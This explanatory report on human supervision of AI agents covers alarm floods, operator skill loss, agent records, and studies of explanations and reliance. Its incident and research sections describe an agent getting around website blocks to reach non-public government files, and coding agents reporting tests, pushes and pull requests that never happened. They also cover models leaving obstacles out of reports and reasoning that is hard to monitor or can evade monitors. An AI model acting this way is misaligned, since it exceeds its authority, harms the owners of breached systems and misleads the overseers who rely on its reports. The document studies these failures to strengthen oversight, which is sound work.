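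Three documents guide this work: the American standard ISA-18.2; IEC 62682, the international standard based on it; and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Their best-known figures apply to a single operator.

| Measure | Guide figure |
|---|---|
| Average load that is very likely acceptable | About one alarm every 10 minutes, or 150 a day |
| Highest average load that is manageable | About two every 10 minutes, or 300 a day |
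| Alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

These are rules of thumb for alarms that an operator can often deal with quickly. A question from an agent may take much longer. If each took six minutes, six questions an hour would fill 60 per cent of the operator's time, and she would still have the ordinary alarms to answer. A plant that adds an agent should therefore count alarms and questions against one limit.

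Rationalisation applies well to agents. A team can drop a question if no possible answer would change what the agent does next. It can combine questions from a dozen agents that have noticed the same loss of cooling, though it must take care not to hide a separate fault. It can also cap how many questions an agent may mark as urgent, because the label is useless if most questions have it.

### The Milford Haven explosion

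On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people, none of them seriously. A thunderstorm that morning had disturbed several units, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady them. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up until it overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe from the drum broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire.

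The official investigation, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 1997, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.3 seconds, about 26 times the threshold for a flood in the table above, and too fast for anyone to read them all, let alone work out which one mattered.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion at the refinery. HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists the misleading valve signal, poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. An operator with ten alarms would still have seen the valve displayed as open. An AI agent summarising the same signals could have confidently repeated the mistake, unless it noticed that liquid was flowing into the vessel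 but not out.

HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Carrying on was more dangerous than shutting down, as it was at the invented pump, even though the plant was still working and a shutdown is expensive and carries its own risks.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* recommends documenting the operator's response to alarms and limiting the total number of alarms to what one person can monitor. It also recommends adding a critical high-level alarm, which would promptly start removing the liquid, to drums like the one that overfilled.

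### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

Milford Haven is one accident with several causes, so it can't show how much rationalisation helps by itself. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this in a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23, gave each group more support than the last, and analysed data from 87 people.

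The first group had no special support. The second had rationalised alarms, and the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had both, plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure suited to the situation. The system only advised, and participants made all the changes.

Every participant faced three faults. In the first, a tank's pressure control failed, and in the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. In the third and hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, so participants had to keep the temperature down for 18 minutes until help arrived.

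| Support added | Pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalised alarms | Fewer alarms | No clear difference | Fewer failures |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Mixed | No clear benefit |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, milder consequences | No clear benefit |

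The AI advice was most useful when the situation was already manageable, while the simpler step of cleaning up the alarms helped in the flood. This contrast is tentative because the result for failures in the flood had a *p*-value of 0.034 and was one of 31 comparisons between the first two groups. If cleaning up the alarms had no effect, we would expect one or two of those comparisons to fall below 0.05 by chance. The AI results on reaction and recovery times are much stronger, with *p*-values that round to zero.

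But the speed results don't show that the advice was good. The researchers measured reaction time from the start of the fault. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a companion paper that compares people with and without the AI panel, the panel gave the cause of the predicted failure before the alarm. People who hear about a fault sooner will react sooner. A fifth group with the early warning but no advice would have separated the effect of the warning from the effect of the advice.

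The AI group also didn't fail detectably less often in any of the three scenarios. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, even a drop in failures from 50 to 30 per cent would usually not be statistically significant, so the advice may have helped in the flood without the experiment detecting it. Amazu and colleagues conclude that the system may be of limited use in very demanding situations and warn against relying on it too much. At one point they credit it with faster recovery in all three scenarios, but they didn't measure recovery time in the third.

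An experiment with students can show whether one screen is easier to use than another for trained newcomers under time pressure, but not how often experienced operators would fail. An operator with ten years at the plant might gain less from a shortened procedure because she already knows the steps by heart, and she might be quicker to spot bad advice. No group received deliberately wrong advice, so this experiment can't measure overreliance.

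### Hard cases and less practice

All these arrangements assume that the person who answers can still do the job. Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is still the classic statement of the problem.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people.
2. The remaining tasks include taking over when the automation can't cope, which tends to happen in unusual and difficult conditions.
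3. People keep up a skill by using it, and they understand the current state of a process by working with it.
4. Automation takes away much of that work.
5. So people have to deal with the hardest cases with less practice and a poorer picture of what is going on.

The second step changes error rates even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose an operator diagnoses 100 faults a year, of which 90 are easy and 10 hard, and gets 2 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Her overall error rate is 3.8 per cent. If an agent takes over the easy faults, her error rate rises to 20 per cent, although she is as good as before. To tell whether she is losing skill, managers have to compare her current and earlier error rates on faults of similar difficulty.

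Later evidence supports the argument, with qualifications. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but tended to worsen performance when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

The same year, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand despite years of automated flying. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The second finding is the worrying one for engineers who work with agents, because the agents take over much of the diagnosis.

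A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. None of this evidence comes from engineers supervising AI agents, and a refinery operator's skills may fade faster or slower than a doctor's.

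One response to Bainbridge's argument is to train operators in simulators. An operator can practise handling more pump failures in an afternoon than she would otherwise meet in a career, but the simulator includes only failures that someone anticipated.

Rotating manual work covers more unexpected faults. The operator might diagnose every tenth easy fault herself before she sees the agent's answer. In the example above, that gives her nine a year, a tenth of her former practice on easy faults. It also lets the plant measure how often she and the agent disagree. This takes time, and she will sometimes be wrong where the agent would have been right, so the plant should choose cases where a mistake would do little harm.

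Earlier warning helps with the other half of the problem, the operator's poor understanding of the situation. An operator who takes control an hour before a bearing fails can look at the trend, phone the specialist and send someone to listen to the pump. The formaldehyde experiment gives some support to this, at least for simple faults. But earlier warnings rest on weaker evidence, so they bring more false alarms and a longer queue of warnings to check.

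The handover has to be explicit, however early it comes. The operator needs to know what the agent has changed, which orders are still open and whether it will go on acting. Otherwise she may raise the speed while the agent proposes to lower it, or each may assume the other is watching the temperature.

### Escalation between organisations

An escalation can also fail because the people who could act work for another organization. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines for an internal evaluation broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that the agent got around repeated blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's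 medical records were accessed.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the escalation from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | |
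| OpenAI has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | About 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | About 4 days |

The widely reported delay of 84 days counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The true interval was just under 83 days, a difference so small that it barely helps OpenAI's case.

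The longest delay came before anyone knew about the break-in. If a rule had stopped the agent after a website refused several of its requests, someone could have learned of the problem on the first day. OpenAI found the break-in during a review of old training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI then spent about a month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first can spare the recipient wasted time and needless alarm, but Services Australia could have taken the portal offline after a partial report, and it couldn't protect a system it didn't know was vulnerable. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Kwon, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)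 quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also promised immediate notice and regular updates.

The email went to an address where members of the public report security problems. The government said that staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Prime Minister Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable, and Public Service Minister Gallagher admitted that the government could manage the inbox better. Both criticisms are fair, but a perfectly managed inbox would have saved only a day and a half out of nearly three months.

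The content of the message may have mattered more. According to Information Age, the email reported a "security vulnerability" and no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and rated the incident as "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated the assurance about credentials. Ten days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the apology's account of the incident, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The agency did its own checks, so the email may not explain the low rating, but the minister received an assurance that OpenAI later contradicted.

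A better message would have opened with the main fact, that an AI agent had broken into a government server and run commands on it. It would also have separated what OpenAI had ruled out from what it hadn't yet checked.

If every AI developer sent faster, less complete notices to public inboxes, agencies would face something like an alarm flood, with real break-ins mixed in with hoaxes and minor faults. A developer and an agency can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on a named contact, a phone number that someone answers at night, and a way to prove that the caller is genuine.

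## Seeing what an agent is doing

Before approving an agent's proposal, answering its question or taking over its work, an engineer has to find out what the agent has been doing. The agent's record, the stored account of its work, can contain a plan, a log, reasoning text and a report. These differ in who produces them and how an engineer can check them.

| Part of the record | Who produces it | How an engineer can check it |
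|---|---|---|
| Plan: what the agent intends to do | The model, before it starts | Compare it with the log afterwards |
| Log: tool calls, their results and any changes | The software around the model, as each call happens | Compare it with the files, orders or machinery |
| Reasoning text: working notes on the way to an action | The model, as it works | Only indirectly, by changing the inputs and seeing what else changes |
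| Report: what the agent did and achieved | The model, at the end | Compare it with the log and with the world |

The log is the most dependable of the four because the model doesn't write it. But a log entry shows only the command the agent sent and the response it received. If the controller acknowledges a command to slow the pump to 90 per cent, the operator still needs a speed reading or a flow meter to know that the pump slowed.

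### Three levels of transparency

An accurate record can still leave out information the operator needs. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts that information into three levels. The paper, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, is about people who supervise military robots and software agents. Its model builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness as noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

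| Level | What it covers | Message from the pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Drive-end vibration is 7.8 mm/s, up from 4.5 yesterday. I'm trying to keep the pump running until Thursday's inspection. I propose lowering its speed from 100 to 90 per cent." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Both sensors show the rise, and its frequency matches a worn outer ring. I considered a larger cut, but below 85 per cent the process gets too little cooling water." |
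| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "At 90 per cent, I put the chance that the bearing fails before Thursday at 15 per cent, against 40 per cent at full speed. The process should run about 2 degrees warmer. I have few records of this bearing type, so both percentages are rough." |

An operator doesn't always need all three. Chen and colleagues say that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

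The pump agent's three messages also differ in how easily the operator can check them. She can compare the first with a gauge right away. The plant can test the third over time by counting how many of the bearings the agent gave a 15 per cent chance of failure actually failed. The second is the hardest to check, because the agent can be right about the bearing even if it didn't reach the diagnosis the way it describes.

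Most of the experimental support for the model comes from military simulations. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several of them. People who monitored a simulated supply robot understood and predicted its behaviour better when its display covered all three levels rather than only the first two. Students who reviewed an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles also made their best decisions with the fullest display, although in one of two studies they took longer to decide.

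In another experiment, an agent suggested changes to a convoy's route. Participants who knew little about the route became less complacent when the agent gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the message also gave the age of the information, they became complacent again, perhaps because they weren't sure how to interpret it. But engineers often need to know how old a source is, as with the outdated wiki page at Amazon. A message that explained what the age implied, for example that the fog might have lifted since, could work better.

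*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments and finds that transparency was generally beneficial, though its effect varied between tasks. Nine of the experiments were military, only one was nuclear, and all predate current language-model agents. The three levels are a sensible checklist for designing a plant's screens, but little direct evidence from plants supports them.

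### Plans, actions and reports compared

In experiments of this kind, researchers choose what the display shows, but a coding agent writes its own plan and report. An engineer therefore also has to check whether they match what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined this in 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects.

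They sorted every tool call into one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command. A language model picked out the steps in the agents' plans and the claims in their final messages, and software sorted these into the same six types. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could then measure how far an agent had departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

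Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads and edits the file, then reads and edits it again. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is one third. If the agent then reports an edit and a test run, both are in the plan but only the edit is in the log, so the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

In the 2,646 sessions that had both a usable plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28 per cent of the planned steps. The 28 per cent is approximate because a hand check showed that the language model had invented 33 of 171 planned steps. Straying further from a plan wasn't a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later.

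The final reports referred to only 9.4 per cent of the agents' actions, mostly because the reports were so short. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counted as covering one. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. In a session with those numbers, coverage couldn't have exceeded 7 per cent however good the report was. The figure also gives a deletion missing from the report the same weight as a missing mention of a file that the agent opened and closed again.

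How much a report left out barely helped predict whether developers would later change the work. Reports on work they changed were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Part of this result follows from how the two measures are calculated. A report can score as closer to the plan only if the log omits or reorders some planned steps, because otherwise any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The two measures could therefore rise together even if agents wrote their reports at random. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the plans, logs and reports, but that doesn't remove the link.

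The individual cases are more persuasive. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed changes to the shared repository, and a third that it had opened a pull request, but neither action was in the log. A hand check of 99 claims found no supporting action for 63 of them. The sample consisted of claims that simple matching rules couldn't place, so this isn't an error rate for reports in general. A claim without support in the log may also be true, for example if the developer ran the tests in another window.

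Newer models don't necessarily write more complete reports. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two later models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### What people read

Interviews with developers showed that they rarely watch an agent live and often rely on its plan. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four engineers at a software company in the Philippines, with experience ranging from under one year to more than ten. Each used the coding agent Cline to write a script that finds an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet, copies a column and creates a new workbook.

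Three engineers read the planning conversation carefully, and the fourth skimmed it. While the agent worked, two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, they judged the work mainly by whether the Excel file was correct. None could recall how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

A test of four people on one small task can't show how common this is. Forgetting the number of functions matters little if the spreadsheet works, and the engineers weren't allowed to look back at the code. It matters more that two of them didn't understand the first function, because a script that works on one folder of files may fail on the next.

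A better display might help people find errors without reading everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its work as a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots.

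The first study used this existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, but only two were in the cart.

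For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's steps. Participants caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with it.
- A short text linked its statements to screenshots. With this one they caught 52 per cent.
- A checklist showed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. It did best, at 65 per cent, but took the longest to use.

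Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sound process can still contain one bad step, such as an invented ticket price.

The third study put the checklist next to the full list of steps and linked the two. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows below.

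| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. It seems to have helped them find errors faster when they did catch them, but also made them more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only barely statistically significant. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

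The checklist's design may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly treated a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick next to it.

### Whether a complete log is enough

An engineer could rely on the log instead of the agent's account. An agent affects the world only through its tools, so if the software around it logs every tool call, the log contains everything the agent does. Anyone with the log can find any mistake, so people can supervise the agent.

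Suppose a maintenance planner asks the pump agent to order an inspection of the worn bearing. The agent makes 300 tool calls. Nearly all of them read sensor data and old repair notes, and one creates the order. At call 212, the agent also closes an older work order for the pump, marking it as a duplicate although it was for a leaking seal. The log records every call accurately, but the planner doesn't read it because, at 20 seconds an entry, that would take an hour and 40 minutes, far longer than ordering the inspection by hand.

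She reads the agent's report instead: "I've ordered a bearing inspection for Thursday. Vibration is stable." Both sentences are true, but neither suggests that the agent closed another order, so the seal keeps leaking until somebody asks why no one has come to fix it.

The log is still valuable because without it the planner might never learn who closed the order. But the argument holds only if someone who can find a mistake does so in time. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to find the mistake.

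Ordinary software can do much of the reading. If 297 of the 300 calls only read data, a program can list the other three:

- Created an order to inspect the drive-end bearing
- Added a note to the pump's history
- Closed the order to repair the leaking seal

The planner would probably spot the third line within seconds. The model should not help write this list, because it could leave the line out again. A diff does the same for code, but it doesn't show emails a coding agent sent or cloud services it changed.

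A list of changes is less useful when the harmful change looks like the rest. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether software can find, in a long session, the decision that the user should have verified. In one example, an agent that is cleaning up deletes saved data the user wanted to keep. That deletion could appear in a list with 40 harmless ones, and only someone who knew what the user wanted could pick it out.

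Other mistakes leave no entry in the log. If the agent in the aquarium task never opened the page with the youth price, the log can't contain that page. An automatic checker has the same problem. The *VeriCUA* (2026) checker, built for agents that operate computers, gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording contains no evidence about it. It can check more with live access to the system, but only if engineers can equip the system for that. Each check also takes dozens of calls to tools and models.

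### The limits of reasoning text

Reasoning text might show the planner why the agent closed the order, which the log does not. If the agent wrote "same pump, so probably a duplicate", she would see the mistake at once. But this works only if the text is faithful, meaning it matches what produced the action.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A. Those models are old now, but engineers can use the same method on a current agent. If an agent has diagnosed a fault in a pump, for example, they could delete the last repair from the pump's history and ask for the diagnosis again.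 If the diagnosis changes, and the original reasoning never mentioned the repair, that reasoning left out something that affected the diagnosis.

Engineers may not see the full text either. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 11.5 per cent of sessions contained any separate reasoning text. The typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the coding tools stored summaries.

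AI companies also use software to check a model's reasoning text for signs that the model is about to do harm. A model's monitorability is how well people can tell such things about its actions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its tests showed "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to a safety document quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI says the model could also evade its monitors, but this finding comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to try. The company hasn't seen Astra hide messages in innocent-looking text, and found it less likely than an earlier model to break security and safety restrictions.

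The tests make harmless-looking reasoning weaker evidence of harmless behaviour, though they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in everyday work. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions from their reasoning text and rarely raises a false alarm. If it flags nothing, the odds that the action is harmful fall to about a tenth of what they were. If it catches only 50 per cent, the odds fall to about half. With either monitor, a worrying passage is still a good reason to investigate.

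In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. They studied how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, which can let them leave steps out of the text, and how well models control what they write, which can let them make the text look different. Models that predict text better also tended to be better at reasoning without writing, and some kinds of training can increase control over the text. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

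For the pump, the operator can use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look first, then check the vibration curve. The next section discusses whether reading an agent's reasons leads people to better decisions.

### What a usable record contains

Agent developers often describe how they log actions, but much less often say who was entitled to order them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found clear descriptions of monitoring or traces in 37. It notes that a logged call doesn't show who authorized it, whether anyone checked it first, or what happens if another person disputes the result. Melo wants the record to include what the AI system suggested, its reasons and evidence, and who approved the suggestion.

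For one change to the pump's speed, a usable entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted | The pump agent, through its own account |
| Action and result | Changed the speed setting from 100 to 90 per cent at 14:07; the flow meter showed the drop at 14:08 |
| Authority | The operator on shift approved this change at 14:06; a copy of the screen she saw is attached |
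| Inputs | Copies of the vibration readings and repair history that the agent used |
| Version | The exact model, instructions and tools in use at the time |
| How to undo it | Set the speed back to 100 per cent, and check the process temperature, because heat may have built up |

An agent needs its own account so that the log shows whether the agent or the engineer made a change. If they share a login, investigators have to rely on the engineer's memory. The agent's account shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log.

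The record should hold copies of the agent's inputs, or at least point to versions that can't change, because the content behind an ordinary link may change later. If an outdated wiki page misleads an agent and somebody corrects the page the day after the incident, an investigator who follows the link won't see the information that caused the mistake.

Recording the model version is most useful when a team discovers a fault in the model. If one version misdiagnoses loose sensors as worn bearings, the team can search for every diagnosis that version made and recheck it. The record also has to include the original answer, because agents can choose different steps each time and rerunning the old version on the same inputs may not reproduce it.

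Teams should write and test the undo step before the agent acts. A backup may be too old to help much, as happened at PocketOS. For an action that nobody can undo, such as an email to a customer, the entry should name the person who will deal with the consequences.

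## Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation is an account of why an agent chose or recommended something. Suppose the pump agent recommends replacing a bearing next Thursday. The record shows which sensors it read and which orders it created, but not why it picked Thursday. A confidence figure, such as a 90 per cent chance that Thursday is early enough, gives the maintenance planner nothing to check. An explanation might be that the vibration has the frequency of a worn outer ring and will reach the alarm limit in about ten days.

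A justification written after the decision can read exactly like a faithful explanation. Suppose the agent picked Thursday by copying last year's schedule, and wrote about the outer ring only when the planner asked for a reason. The justification isn't faithful, because the ring played no part in the choice. The planner may still be able to use it. If she can confirm from the vibration curve that the limit is ten days away, Thursday is a sound date however the agent chose it. But she would be wrong to expect the agent to pick an earlier date the next time a ring wears faster.

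### Persuasive explanations and useful ones

An explanation is persuasive if people accept the advice more often after reading it. It is useful if it helps them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the agent's recommendations are right 80 per cent of the time, so the odds that any one of them is right are 4 to 1. When the planner reads an explanation and finds it convincing, the odds should change as follows:

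odds after = odds before × (share of right recommendations that come with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong ones that do)

If the agent writes a convincing explanation for 95 per cent of its right recommendations and 95 per cent of its wrong ones, seeing such an explanation leaves the odds that a recommendation is right at 4 to 1. The planner may feel much surer, but she has learned nothing about whether the recommendation is right. If only 19 per cent of the wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, seeing one raises the odds to 20 to 1, a chance of about 95 per cent.

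A merely persuasive explanation can still raise the number of correct decisions. If the agent is right more often than the planner, anything that makes her agree with it more often will improve her decisions on average. But an order to accept every recommendation would do the same, and the plant would no longer have anyone checking the agent.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether such a person relied on the advice. Two shares remain:

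- Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both shares and a cruder measure, the percentage of all final decisions that match the advice. A small example shows what the cruder measure misses. Two planners each decide in 100 cases whether a pump needs an inspection. Each planner gets 70 right at first, and the agent gets 80 right.

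| First decision and advice | Cases | Planner A right in the end | Planner B right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Planner wrong, advice right | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Planner right, advice wrong | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 87 |

Both planners ended up agreeing with the agent in 91 cases. But planner A switched to right advice 70 per cent of the time and held firm against wrong advice 30 per cent of the time, while planner B's shares were 95 and 80 per cent. When A disagreed with the agent, she gave way in 70 per cent of cases whether it was right or wrong. Her two shares add up to 100 per cent, as they would for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad. Only a higher total shows an ability to tell them apart. A did better than she would have alone but worse than the agent, and B did better than both A and the agent.

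Measuring the second share takes many cases if the agent is rarely wrong. If the agent errs 5 per cent of the time, and the planner is right at first in four out of five of those cases, only 4 in every 100 decisions will be useful. Collecting 30 useful cases would take about 750 decisions, so a plant that wants to measure this share would have to insert wrong advice in a training exercise.

### Heat maps in a circuit-board factory

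The best industrial evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The analysis covered 48 employees with quality-control experience. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with each image shown next to a picture of a faultless board. An AI system gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100, and employees knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map that coloured the places the system flagged as possible faults.

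| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. The heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without slowing workers down. They also met the test of usefulness, since workers who had them followed right predictions more often and wrong ones less often.

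The second of those results rests on very few images. The AI system's scores imply that it misjudged only 5 of the 200 boards, missing 2 defects and flagging 3 good boards. On average, workers with heat maps corrected about 4.8 of these mistakes and workers without them about 4.3. The heat maps helped more on the 195 boards that the system had judged correctly. Workers without heat maps wrongly overruled it on about 13 of these boards, and workers with heat maps on about 3.

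It is also debatable how much of this benefit came from explaining the score. Senoner and colleagues point out that both groups received the same prediction, but a heat map, unlike a low score, shows which of a board's many components is at fault. A plain arrow pointing to that component might have worked as well without explaining the score.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment in early 2024 with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. Radiologists with heat maps were more willing to accept the system's predictions, whether right or wrong. They followed more of the right ones (82.1 per cent against 72.4) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8 per cent against 57.7). The researchers explain their results by saying that heat maps made experts better at both following right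 predictions and overruling wrong ones, but that was true only in the factory.

The factory experiment covered one shift at one site, and its system scored pictures but took no actions. Defects were much more common than on a normal day, which may have kept people alert. Nobody recorded the workers' first judgements, so the two shares can't be calculated for them.

### Dashboards and chat for drone alerts

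Both shares are available for a newer experiment on drone security alerts. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to judge 20 alerts from a system that looks for attacks in a drone's network traffic and movements. The system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about 6. Participants recorded a verdict before and after using the interface.

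One group saw no explanation. The second had a dashboard that charted the measurements that had influenced each alert, showed what changes would have reversed it, and let users try other values. The third could put questions to a language model, which answered in ordinary language using the same analyses.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the system's | 74% | 86% | 89% |
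| Switched when wrong at first and the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Held firm when right at first and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both explanations improved the scores in the last row, but much of the improvement could have come from people agreeing with the alerts more often, since anyone who agreed with every alert would have scored 70 per cent. That row alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations worked. The third row is alarming because people who could chat about an alert abandoned nearly nine in ten of their correct judgements when the system contradicted them.

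The two shares add up to less than 100 per cent in every group, which would mean that participants gave way to wrong advice more readily than to right advice. This is possible, because the researchers deliberately included alerts about which the system was confident and wrong. The low totals could also come partly from how the shares were calculated. With six wrong alerts each, some participants may have had two or fewer chances to hold firm, and scoring those who had none as zero would lower the average.

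Nguyen and colleagues compared all three groups in a single test and did not test chat against the dashboard separately. With 19 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap between 29 and 11 per cent could be chance. The gap between 57 and 11 per cent is unlikely to be chance, though the published test results for reliance look stronger than groups of this size would normally produce. Participants needed experience with AI, which is not the same as experience in guarding drones.

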